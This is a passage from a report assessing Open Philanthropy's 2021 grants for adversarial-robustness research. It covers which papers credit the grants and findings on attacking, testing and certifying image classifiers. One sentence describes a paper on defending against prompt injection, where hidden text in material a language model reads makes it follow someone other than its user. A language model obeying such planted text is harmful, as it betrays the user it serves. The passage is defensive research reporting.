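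Even if the assumption holds, some results will carry over better than others. Researchers can try searching for a model's worst input and training on it with models that handle text or control machines. A proof that no pixel change of up to 8/255 will alter a label is much more specialised, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. So in 2021 Open Philanthropy had more reason to expect this research to produce useful habits and general methods than defences that would work unchanged in later systems.

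### Whether industry would do the work anyway

Critch doubted that robustness research would do much to prevent an extinction-scale catastrophe. In a 2020 post, he scored ten research areas, stressing that the scores were "entirely subjective". He gave robustness to changing conditions 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, tied with preference learning for the lowest score, and gave interpretability and accountability 8 each. He did not score adversarial robustness separately, so his rating applies most directly to Robin Jia's grant, which covered performance on unfamiliar data as well as attacks.

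He argued that technology companies need robust systems to sell products, so they will work on robustness without encouragement. He scored the area's neglect at 5 out of 10 in 2015 and 3 in 2020, and expected it to fall to 1 by 2030. He also thought researchers paid too little attention to problems that arise when many AI systems and institutions interact.

The strength of this objection depends partly on how companies decide when to release a product. If they wait until it reaches a fixed level of reliability, better robustness methods will lead to an earlier release without making the product safer. If they weigh reliability against speed and cost, better methods should make the product more reliable. Both probably happen, to degrees that vary with the product and how visible its failures are to customers.

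Hendrycks, Steinhardt and their colleagues thought commercial incentives would produce systems that were only partly robust, because companies have little reason to prepare for events outside their past experience. They gave the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, as an example of competition leading a company to take shortcuts on safety. Their paper appeared in September 2021, after most of the grants had been made, so it can't have prompted those. It is also only partly independent support for the grants, since Open Philanthropy was already funding Steinhardt's students.

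Critch's objection partly conflicts with the complaint about unrealistic attacks. If nobody is likely to attack a product with tiny pixel changes, companies have little commercial reason to defend against them, and a charitable funder has less reason to fear duplicating the companies' work. Google had nevertheless employed Goodfellow's team to study such problems, and universities were interested too. In a later post, Hendrycks listed adversarial robustness among the topics already well known to machine-learning researchers and said that many other safety topics remained extremely neglected.

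Some researchers saw no clear line between safety work and the rest of machine learning. Pushmeet Kohli, who worked on robustness at DeepMind, thought robustness and alignment problems arise throughout the development of machine learning systems and need attention from everyone in the field, according to a summary by Robert Wiblin that Bensinger reproduced in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*. If Kohli was right, ordinary robustness research improves safety, but it is harder to say what a safety funder adds by paying for more of it.

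### Paying for results or for researchers

Open Philanthropy could have had good reason to make the grants even if it doubted the research itself would matter much. In his 2017 talk, Dewey described its strategy as field building, meaning increasing the number and quality of people working on AI risk. He pointed out that nobody can try several ways of influencing the long-term future and see which works, but a funder can at least measure whether a field is growing. He wanted professors who could take on students, and expected many of the best ideas to come from PhD students who had started on these problems early.

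Robustness was a convenient place to look for such people because academic researchers already respected the subject and could work on it without accepting any argument about human extinction. Hendrycks later wrote that much of the academic audience for the 2021 paper would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Olsson also saw useful skills outside self-described safety teams. Her guide for engineers, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), suggested that newcomers could train for safety jobs by working on robustness proofs and defences against adversarial examples.

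The two aims call for different choices. A funder who wants particular results should care a great deal about the threat model and, after the 2018 criticism, might ask for a more realistic one. A funder who wants to bring people into safety research should care less about the threat model than about whether the recipients and their students go on to work on safety. Two of the three reasons for the Boneh and Tramèr gift fit the second aim, as does the decision to give about half of the 2021 money to early-career researchers. Large grants to established professors could serve either aim, because professors also train students.

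But a grant that pays people to continue their existing work may not lead them to try anything new. Dewey seemed aware of this in 2017. He described Open Philanthropy's interests as "a little bit unusual" and said its staff spent a lot of time talking with professors and students to find projects that suited both sides. Critch's ratings suggest why such conversations might matter. He gave robustness 4 out of 10 for what someone could learn from it about existential risk, well above his score for its direct usefulness. He thought it could help researchers consider how society copes with changing conditions, but doubted that most people in the field thought about their work that way.

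## Which papers credit the grants

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a list of papers that came out of the robustness grants, and its page on Tsipras's award mentions no results. The best remaining evidence is in the papers' acknowledgements, where researchers name their funders. A paper counts as credited if its acknowledgements name Open Philanthropy. Other money may have paid for a grant holder's other papers.

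A missing credit proves little, because recipients may not have had to acknowledge the money and researchers can forget to mention a funder.

The acknowledgements in the 2020 study of adaptive attacks by Tramèr and colleagues credit Open Philanthropy for a gift supporting Tramèr. This could be mistaken for a credit to the 2021 grants, because two of his coauthors, Mądry and Brendel, received robustness grants that year. But the study lists each person's funding separately, and Mądry's and Brendel's support came from American and German government bodies.

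Many papers give a single list of funders for everyone involved. They usually identify government awards by number but give only Open Philanthropy's name, so a reader can't tell which of its awards they credit. A search for "Open Philanthropy" would miss Brendel's 2023 papers, which misspell the name as "Open Philantropy Foundation".

### The papers checked

The table below covers fourteen papers. Most are included because their results come up in later sections, and a few because they show whom a recipient credited before or soon after a grant. The table is not a random sample or a complete list of the recipients' papers, so the share of its papers that credit a grant cannot be used to estimate the share among everything the recipients published.

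Three of the papers that credit the grants come from Mądry's work at MIT. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), which Mądry wrote with Santurkar, Tsipras and others, presents a way to change how a trained model makes decisions. *Datamodels* (2022) is about data attribution, or estimating how much each training example contributed to a given prediction. *ContextCite* (2024) traces a language model's statement to the parts of a supplied text that caused it.

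Schmidt worked on four of the papers. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) and *DataComp* (2023) credit Open Philanthropy. All three examine the data used to train models such as CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. The fourth, *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), does not credit Open Philanthropy.

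Brendel's three papers are about how well people can understand what happens inside an image model. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) and *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) credit the grant, but *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) does not. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), from the same line of work, came out before Brendel's grant.

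Of Hein's two papers, *RobustBench* (2020), a standard test for comparing defences, does not credit the grant. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), on measuring how similar two pictures look, does credit it.

The last two papers credit Open Philanthropy, but probably or possibly for other awards. Raghunathan co-wrote *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). *SecPO* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection, in which text hidden in material a language model reads makes the model follow someone other than its user. *SecPO* cites five of Wagner's earlier papers, four of them on the same kind of defence, so it probably comes from his group.

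| Paper | Date | Grant recipient | Credit to Open Philanthropy | Other funders named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* | December 2021 | Mądry, Santurkar, Tsipras | Yes, no person specified | National Science Foundation, DARPA, US Air Force, Google and Facebook fellowships |
| *Datamodels* | February 2022 | Mądry | Yes, no person specified | National Science Foundation, DARPA |
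| *ContextCite* | September 2024 | Mądry | Yes, no person specified | National Science Foundation |
| *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* | September 2021 | Schmidt | None | National Science Foundation, DARPA, Allen Institute for AI |
| *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* | May 2022 | Schmidt | Yes, no person specified | National Science Foundation |
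| *Quality Not Quantity* | August 2022 | Schmidt | Yes, no person specified | National Science Foundation, Allen Institute for AI; computing from Hugging Face |
| *DataComp* | April 2023 | Schmidt | Yes, no person specified | National Science Foundation, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Western Digital, Allen Institute for AI and others |
| *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* | June 2021 | Brendel | None | German research ministry, German Research Foundation, a US intelligence research agency |
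| *Don't trust your eyes* | June 2023 | Brendel | Yes, for Brendel only | German research ministry, German Research Foundation, Vector Institute |
| *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* | July 2023 | Brendel | Yes, for Brendel only | German research ministry, German Research Foundation |
| *RobustBench* | October 2020, revised 2021 | Hein | None | German research ministry and German Research Foundation for Hein; US science and military funders for others |
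| *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* | February 2025 | Hein | Yes, no person specified | German Research Foundation; computing from the Center for AI Safety |
| *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* | February 2022 | Raghunathan | Yes, for Raghunathan's fellowship and for Percy Liang | National Science Foundation, Google, Sloan Foundation and others |
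| *SecPO* | October 2026 | Probably Wagner | Yes, as one of several gifts | Noyce Foundation, Google, NVIDIA, Tinker |

Papers tend to credit Open Philanthropy after its grants begin. Mądry's listed funding does not include it in his 2017 paper with colleagues or in Tramèr's 2020 study, but all three of Mądry's later papers in the table credit it. Schmidt and his co-authors left it out of their acknowledgements in September 2021, a month before his award, and included it the following May. This is what one would expect if researchers started crediting a funder when its money began paying for their work.

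Two papers from Tübingen do not mention the grants. Brendel's paper came out in June 2021, several months after his grant. The revised *RobustBench* thanks reviewers from a 2021 conference, so Hein and his co-authors were still editing the acknowledgements after his grant. Both projects may have been too far along to need new money, since the first version of *RobustBench* dates from October 2020.

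### Credits that may refer to other awards

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* mentions Open Philanthropy twice in its acknowledgements, but neither mention appears to refer to the $87,829 grant for Raghunathan's postdoctoral work. One is for her Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship. The other is for Liang, whose research Open Philanthropy had funded separately since 2017, according to Longterm Wiki. The paper appeared six months after the postdoctoral grant, so the grant may have paid for some of her time, but the acknowledgements are not evidence that it did.

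The credit in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* could refer to any of three grants, because Mądry, Santurkar and Tsipras each received one in 2021. It most likely refers to Mądry's. The paper also lists two National Science Foundation grants and a DARPA contract with the same numbers that Tramèr and colleagues gave for Mądry's funding in 2020, and it came out only four months after the Stanford grants to Santurkar and Tsipras. No paper, therefore, clearly credits either of those two grants.

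*SecPO* credits Open Philanthropy, but it is doubtful that Wagner's 2021 grant funded the paper. The three-year grant began in early 2021, so it should have ended in early 2024, more than two years before the paper. Some of the money may have been left over, or Open Philanthropy may have made a later gift. The group may also have reused an old list of funders, which would explain why the name "Open Philanthropy" still appears in the acknowledgements almost a year after the organisation changed it.

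A large group of researchers at several institutions worked on *DataComp*, and its acknowledgements don't show who received each gift. The credit to Open Philanthropy probably refers to Schmidt's grant, because his two smaller papers from 2022 also name Open Philanthropy, but another member of the group could have had separate support.

Hein's 2025 paper appeared about a year after his grant should have ended, but its credit is easier to match to a grant because the only other award listed for Tübingen was Brendel's.

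### How much of one paper the grant could claim

*Datamodels* shows how hard it is to assign a share of a paper to one funder. Its acknowledgements name four awards:

- National Science Foundation grant CCF-1553428
- National Science Foundation grant CNS-1815221
- support from Open Philanthropy, with no number or amount
- DARPA contract HR001120C0015

The simplest method is to divide the credit equally. Open Philanthropy then gets a quarter of the credit for the paper if each award counts once, or a third if each funder counts once. Counting by award, it gets half the credit for *ContextCite*, which also lists one National Science Foundation grant, and about 6% for *DataComp*, which lists sixteen grants and gifts in total, excluding fellowships for individual researchers. These shares don't measure how much each funder spent.

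*Datamodels* appeared about one year into the grant, when the laboratory would have used about $477,000 at an even rate of spending. That figure is a rough upper limit on the grant money spent on the paper, since the grant also had to cover the laboratory's other work, probably including *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*.

*Datamodels* had five authors: Andrew Ilyas, Sung Min Park, Logan Engstrom, Guillaume Leclerc and Mądry. If the first four were students who spent the whole year on this project, they would have cost $200,000 to $228,000, based on the range of $50,000 to $57,000 each suggested by Open Philanthropy's other grants. The grant was large enough to pay for all four, with some left for computing. But the acknowledgements are also consistent with it paying for none of them, if the government awards covered their salaries and the Open Philanthropy money went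 to other people.

Some resources came from outside the four awards. Ilyas and his co-authors began with 5,000 trained models that the researchers Chiyuan Zhang and Vitaly Feldman had given them.

The laboratory could probably have started *Datamodels* without Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant. Mądry already had the other three awards by February 2020, a year before the grant arrived, and one of them had supported the 2017 paper on adversarial training. But a new grant can keep a group together when older awards run out. *ContextCite*, from September 2024, credits none of those three awards, only Open Philanthropy and a different National Science Foundation grant. The case that this paper depended on the 2021 grant is stronger, although the grant's three years should have ended several months earlier.

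### Recipients without a clear credit

Mądry, Schmidt, Brendel and Hein each have at least one paper that probably credits their 2021 grant. Their four grants totaled $3,050,000, or 57% of the money. Wagner's $330,000 grant (6%) has only the doubtful credit in *SecPO*. Santurkar, Tsipras and Raghunathan together received $749,413 (14%), and the one paper checked for each of them does not clearly credit those grants.

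The table includes no papers by Song, Kolter, Xie or Jia, who received the remaining $1,245,000, or 23%. Their papers were not checked for credits to Open Philanthropy. A credit in a later paper by Xie could refer to the 2023 award for his graduate students rather than the 2021 grant.

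## Testing and certifying image classifiers against attack

The recipients' research on image classifiers fits the wording of the grants best. It includes testing classifiers under attack, defending them, and proving that certain attacks can't succeed. Testing is hard because a model that survives an attack may be robust or may only have faced a weak attack, and the score looks the same either way.

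A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly no matter which permitted alteration an attacker chooses. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. According to *RobustBench*, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means roughly that the computing time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Researchers instead use attacks to find an upper bound on robust accuracy and proofs to find a lower bound.

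### A standard attack and a public leaderboard

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks. Two follow the gradient, as the search by Mądry and his colleagues does, but they adjust their own step sizes, and each measures the model's error differently. The third looks for the smallest alteration to an image that changes its label. The fourth tries random changes and uses only the model's output, so it can still work when a defence has spoiled the gradient. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed to fool the model. Users have no settings to tune, so they can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

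RobustBench, which Croce and Hein set up with six colleagues, ranks models from published papers on a public leaderboard. The organisers test the models themselves with AutoAttack instead of relying on the papers' figures. Every model in a ranking is tested with the same limit on changes to each pixel, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. By 2021 the leaderboard included more than 120 evaluations.

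Researchers may build defences that beat only the public test, so the organisers excluded models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models that make random choices, and models that run a search before answering. In their experience, such features usually hinder attacks without making the model much more robust. AutoAttack also raises a warning when its result may be unreliable, and the leaderboard shows a lower figure if another attack does better. For the leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021, AutoAttack gave 66.58% and the best other evaluation gave 66.56%, so the other evaluation found almost nothing that AutoAttack had missed.

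That model also scored well above the 45.8% that Mądry and his colleagues had measured in 2017 under a different attack. Later gains came with much more training data. In conference slides by Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model trained with a million computer-generated images has a robust accuracy of 64.25%, and a 2023 model trained with 50 million has 70.69%. That is a gain of about six points with fifty times as many generated images, although other details of the training probably changed too.

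RobustBench was still the most widely used standard test of adversarial robustness in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). But it ranks only robust models, so it doesn't show how much ordinary accuracy each has lost. *VanillaBench* adds ordinary models for comparison. It finds that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary models' accuracy than early ones did, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the gap can close. Tsipras, Santurkar, Mądry and two co-authors argued in 2019, from a theoretical analysis, that some loss is inherent, while other researchers thought better training could remove it.

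### Checking the attack before trusting the defence

RobustBench excludes some kinds of model, and researchers who invent a new defence still have to attack it themselves. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini proposed a way to check such attacks. The paper's acknowledgements name German funders and not Open Philanthropy. The four researchers compared a robustness claim to a mathematical proof, which a critic can reject by pointing to a mistake in one line, without disproving the theorem. Critics of a defence, however, had usually needed to build a working attack.

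Their test plants a fault in the model and checks whether the researchers' attack finds it. For each test image it works as follows:

1. Make random altered copies of the image, some well inside the permitted limit and some exactly at it.
2. Run the copies through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the numbers that come out.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one answer for the original and the inner copies, and another answer for the copies at the limit. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly.
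4. Run the original attack on this modified network, starting from the unaltered image.

Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should succeed. Only the last layer is new, so whatever hampered the attack in the rest of the original model, such as a useless gradient, will still hamper it. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and his co-authors set the pass mark at 0.95. They also run a random search with about as many attempts as the attack. If it succeeds nearly as often, the planted fault was too easy to find.

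They applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. Zimmermann and his co-authors could use the remaining two to check whether a failed test pointed to a real problem.

In one of the two, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted fault only 4% of the time because a programming error let parts of the model keep changing while the attack ran. With the error fixed and 75 search steps instead of 20, the attack found the fault every time. The corrected attack cut the actual defence's robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

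The other defence, by Yang and colleagues, included a detector meant to reject suspicious images, but the original attack ignored the detector. For defences of this kind, Zimmermann and his co-authors added a reversed test, in which the attack must find an alteration that the detector catches. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the ordinary test by luck, but it should fail the reversed one. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

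Two bad evaluations passed the test. One used a sound attack incorrectly, starting from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes on images it had already misclassified. The test could not expose this error because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. For the other evaluation, the researchers couldn't make the test hard enough, and random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

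Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation. It shows that the attack can find one kind of fault in a model closely related to the defended one. Failing means that the evaluation gives little reason to trust the defence, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. Four of the improved attacks that broke defences still failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

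The 11 out of 13 figure also isn't an estimate of how many published evaluations are bad, because most of the 13 defences had already been broken by others, and all of them proved breakable. Users also have to adjust the test's difficulty, since any attack can pass a very easy test and a good attack can fail a very hard one. Zimmermann and his co-authors suggest starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack with random guessing. When they made the planted fault in one defence gradually harder to find, two weaker attacks began to miss it, while the attack that did the most damage to the real defence still found it every time.

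### Random transformations

Randomised defences show why a strong standard attack isn't enough to test a classifier. A defence of this type makes several copies of a picture, applies a random series of changes to each, such as blurring, rotation and compression, and averages the classifier's answers. An attacker doesn't know which changes the defence will apply. In 2019 Raff and colleagues reported that one such defence, BaRT, had 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences.

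Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that the attack used to support this claim was weak. In the acknowledgements, they thank Open Philanthropy for gifts. The paper came out about halfway through Wagner's grant, so this acknowledgement can be tied to that grant much more clearly than the one in *SecPO*.

Some of BaRT's changes, including compression, have no usable gradient, so Raff and his colleagues had trained small neural networks to imitate the changes and followed the networks' gradients instead. But each pixel these networks produced could depend only on pixels fewer than 11 places away, so they couldn't imitate cropping, which moves parts of a 224-pixel-wide picture much further.

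Sitawarin and his co-authors rebuilt BaRT because the original code was not public, and tested it on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with a limit of 16/255. The attack reduced accuracy to 52.3% with imitated gradients and to 25.2% with exact gradients wherever they existed. Treating BaRT's changes to the image as if they had no effect reduced accuracy to 36.5%, so this also worked better than imitating the gradients.

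BaRT might simply have been a poor example of a good idea. To check this, the researchers built the strongest version they could, choosing from 33 types of change and tuning their strength and frequency with an automated search. They also designed a stronger attack:

| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette (limit 16/255) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (limit 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack | 85.5% | 61.1% |
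| Earlier attack on randomised models | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

An attacker facing a randomised model estimates each gradient from a few random draws, so one step may undo part of the last. The new attack uses a simpler measure of error, which varies less from draw to draw, and carries some of the direction of earlier steps into the next one. AutoAttack did worst because it usually stops as soon as it has fooled the model once, and the same altered picture may fail on the next try. This is good support for RobustBench's decision to leave randomised models out.

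The researchers then trained the defence on examples from their new attack. Its robust accuracy rose to 41.3% on CIFAR-10, still below the 45.3% achieved by a model trained with the 2017 method of Mądry and his colleagues. On Imagenette, it reached only 8.7%. The attack needed more than a thousand steps to come close to its full effect, and the researchers could run only 50 during training.

### Recognising objects by their parts

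Wagner's group also tried to build a better defence. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Sitawarin, Pongmala and their co-authors noted that further gains from adversarial training required exponentially more data and larger models. They added a different kind of information by using training pictures in which people had marked each part of an object, such as an animal's head or leg.

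Their model has two stages. The first produces a map of the parts it detects in the picture. The second is a very small classifier that receives only a summary of the map. In one version, this summary has five numbers for each part: a confidence score, two coordinates for the centre, and the height and width. The researchers adversarially trained both stages together and compared the result with ResNet-50, a common image classifier of similar size.

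They used two training methods. One was the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues. The other, TRADES, has a setting that lets researchers exchange some robustness for accuracy on unaltered pictures. The figures below are for AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255 and for the version with five numbers per part:

| Dataset | Training | ResNet-50, unaltered | ResNet-50, attacked | Part model, unaltered | Part model, attacked |
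|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-ImageNet | 2017 method | 74.7% | 37.7% | 86.5% | 39.2% |
| Cityscapes | 2017 method | 79.5% | 68.4% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| PASCAL-Part | 2017 method | 47.1% | 37.8% | 52.2% | 38.5% |
| Part-ImageNet | TRADES | 90.6% | 7.7% | 90.8% | 24.1% |
| Cityscapes | TRADES | 96.7% | 52.5% | 97.1% | 63.0% |
| PASCAL-Part | TRADES | 80.2% | 12.6% | 88.5% | 29.5% |

The part model did better in every row. The gain was almost all in ordinary accuracy with the 2017 method and mostly in robustness with TRADES. The robustness is still modest in absolute terms. The best TRADES result, 63.0%, comes from a task with only two answers, person or vehicle, where a model that always gave the more common answer would score at least 50% even under attack.

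When an attack succeeded, the first stage often still drew the shapes of the parts correctly but assigned them to the wrong kind of object. Sitawarin and his co-authors suspect that shapes are harder to manipulate than textures, which would explain the gain.

Marking parts by hand takes a lot of work, which has limited the idea. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) notes that researchers had tried these models only on small datasets that suited them, because larger ones lacked the labels. It also criticizes the models for adding many parameters. That objection seems weak here, since the part model had 26.7 million parameters to ResNet-50's 25.6 million.

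### Network design and scale

Xie asked whether some network designs are inherently robust. A convolutional network detects small patterns in neighbouring pixels and combines them layer by layer. A transformer cuts the picture into patches and uses self-attention to relate any patch to any other from the first layer. Some earlier studies had concluded that transformers resist attacks better, but they had compared networks of different sizes and trained them in different ways. One common comparison was between a convolutional network with 25 million parameters and a transformer with 86 million.

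*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021), a study Xie worked on, compared a transformer of about 22 million parameters with ResNet-50. After ordinary training, the two models correctly labelled 76.8% and 76.9% of ImageNet pictures, respectively. AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255 reduced both figures to zero.

After adversarial training, the transformer's accuracy under the same attack was 35.50%, and ResNet-50's was 26.41%. The researchers then changed ResNet-50's activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its result. ResNet-50 normally uses one with a sharp corner, which earlier work had found to hurt adversarial training. When they replaced it with the smooth one that transformers use, ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 35.51%. The transformer's nine-point advantage had therefore come from its activation function rather than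 from self-attention.

They found much the same with visible patches covering up to a tenth of the picture. Without adversarial training, the transformer labelled 47.7% of these pictures correctly and ResNet-50 labelled 19.7% correctly. But the transformer's training had included pictures with pieces cut out and swapped, and ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when its training included similarly altered pictures.

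Bai and colleagues still found that transformers did better on unfamiliar pictures that no attacker had altered, and they credited self-attention. Xie's group soon undermined that explanation in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), matching transformers with purely convolutional networks after three design changes, including cutting the picture into patches. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022), an independent comparison, found no clear winner. Minor changes, such as a different first layer, also made a significant difference to robustness under attack when Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained both kinds of network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*.

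Scale had a larger effect. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a transformer with about a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web pictures from DataComp, the project Schmidt had worked on. Under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255, the model correctly labelled 71.0% of a sample of 5,000 ImageNet pictures, compared with the previous best of 59.6%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 78.9% to 83.9%.

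They reduced computing time by doing most of the training on small images, 84 pixels wide, with weak attacks. A short second stage used full-sized images and stronger attacks. Even so, the training took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous best model. They estimated that it would have taken about 250 times as much without these reductions.

The smaller models in the study give a rough idea of how much computation robustness requires. The smallest had a robust accuracy of 52.5% under a 20-step attack. One trained with 77 times as much computation reached 68.2%, a gain of about 2.5 points per doubling. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a ceiling, but improvement at this rate still takes a lot of computation. The models also differed in size and training data, so the figure can't reliably predict the gain from another doubling.

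The paper credits a gift from Open Philanthropy but does not specify which of Xie's two awards it was. Other organisations, including Google and the Center for AI Safety, supported the computing.

### Proofs by randomised smoothing

All the robust accuracies above are upper bounds. Before his grant, Kolter had worked on a way to get lower bounds, published in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The method works with any classifier, however large. It makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to each, drawn separately for every colour value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label is the final answer.

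Random transformations had failed as a defence, but noise of this kind has a known mathematical form, which makes a proof possible. The noisy copies of a slightly altered picture look much like the noisy copies of the original, so the share of votes for each label can't change quickly. Suppose the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes, and an attacker moves the picture a distance r. In the worst case, the label's share falls to:

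$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse, turning a share into a position on the curve. Distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on the scale from 0 to 1. The label is certain to win as long as it keeps more than half the votes, and it does so at every distance below:

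$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. If the attacker moves the picture by 0.5, the label keeps at least 91% of the votes. At a distance of 1 it keeps at least 63%, and at 1.16 the guarantee ends.

Finding the exact share of votes would take infinitely many noisy copies, so researchers estimate a lower bound from a sample and accept a small risk that it is too high. If all the votes agree, 688 copies are enough to conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. The number of copies needed rises quickly with distance. With the same noise, a guarantee up to a distance of 2 would need about 218,000 copies, all with the same label. More noise would extend the guarantee for a given p, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p.

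A distance of 1.16 is small. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a guarantee at that distance covers every change of up to 5/255 per value, but not the usual limit of 8/255, which can add up to a distance of 1.74. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by the smallest step in an ordinary image file moves the picture by 1.52, which is beyond the guarantee.

### Cleaning up the noise with a diffusion model

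Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so users of randomised smoothing usually had to train a classifier specially for noise. In 2020 Salman and colleagues put a separate program in front of the classifier to remove the noise first. The proof still holds because the noise remover and the classifier together count as a single model. But the noise remover itself still needed training, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains.

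*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), of which Kolter was a co-author, used a diffusion model for this job. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting with noise and gradually removing it, so they have already learned what smoothing needs. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Add noise to the picture, and scale the result to match a stage at which the diffusion model expects that much noise.
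2. Ask the diffusion model to estimate the clean picture.
3. Give the estimate to an ordinary classifier.

The match in the first step uses a formula. If α is the diffusion model's setting for a given stage, the amount of noise at that stage is:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

For σ = 0.5, this gives α = 0.8. Users repeat the three steps for every noisy copy and count the votes as before. The phrase "for free" in the title refers to the fact that users can take both models ready-made.

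Researchers compare such methods by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model is guaranteed to label correctly even if they are altered by up to a given distance. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* reported higher certified accuracy than any earlier method for distances up to 2 on ImageNet, but only for quite small changes, up to 0.5, on CIFAR-10.

*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) soon went further by combining a diffusion model with classifiers already trained to handle noise. It raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a distance of 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%. That was a large gain in provable accuracy, but a distance of 1.5 is slightly too small to cover changing every value in an image by the smallest possible amount.

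The diffusion model also introduces errors. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, removing the noise in many small steps is slow, and mistakes build up until the cleaned picture may differ considerably from the original. A classifier can lose votes on such a picture even if nobody has attacked it.

### Beyond the stated limit

The 71.0% from Xie's group is an upper bound on robust accuracy on that sample for changes of up to 4/255 per value. The 53.0% from *DiffSmooth* means that at least this share of the test pictures is safe from every change within a distance of 1.5, apart from a small risk of sampling error. The two figures can't be compared directly, because each covers some changes that the other excludes. Neither covers changes that exceed both limits.

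Wang and colleagues also tested their largest model outside the limit used in training, on an attack that restricts only the sum of all the changes. The attacker could, for example, turn about 25 pixels from black to white. The model labelled 46.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with a previous best of 33.8% for models trained against small changes to every value. Some of the robustness therefore carried over, but accuracy was far below 71.0%.

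Proofs give no reliable partial protection of this sort. A patch like those in Bai and colleagues' study, covering a tenth of an ImageNet picture, moves the picture a distance of about 61 if it changes each value beneath it by half the range from black to white. That is more than 50 times the 1.16 in the worked example. The classifier may still recognise the picture, but the proof gives no reason to expect it at that distance.

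## Performance on unfamiliar data

Attacks and proofs assume a stated limit, such as 8/255, on how much an input may change. Nobody can state such a limit for distribution shift, because a deployed model may receive almost any input. Researchers instead collect new test data and measure how far accuracy falls. Jia's grant explicitly covered distribution shift, and Schmidt, Raghunathan and Brendel also worked on it.

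### Measuring robustness against a trend

A model that does well on a familiar test usually does well on a changed one too, so a high score on changed pictures may only mean that the model is good in general. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues took 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training and fitted a trend line that predicts a model's accuracy on a changed test from its accuracy on the standard one. For ImageNetV2, a remake of the ImageNet test set, the line fitted almost perfectly. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the line:

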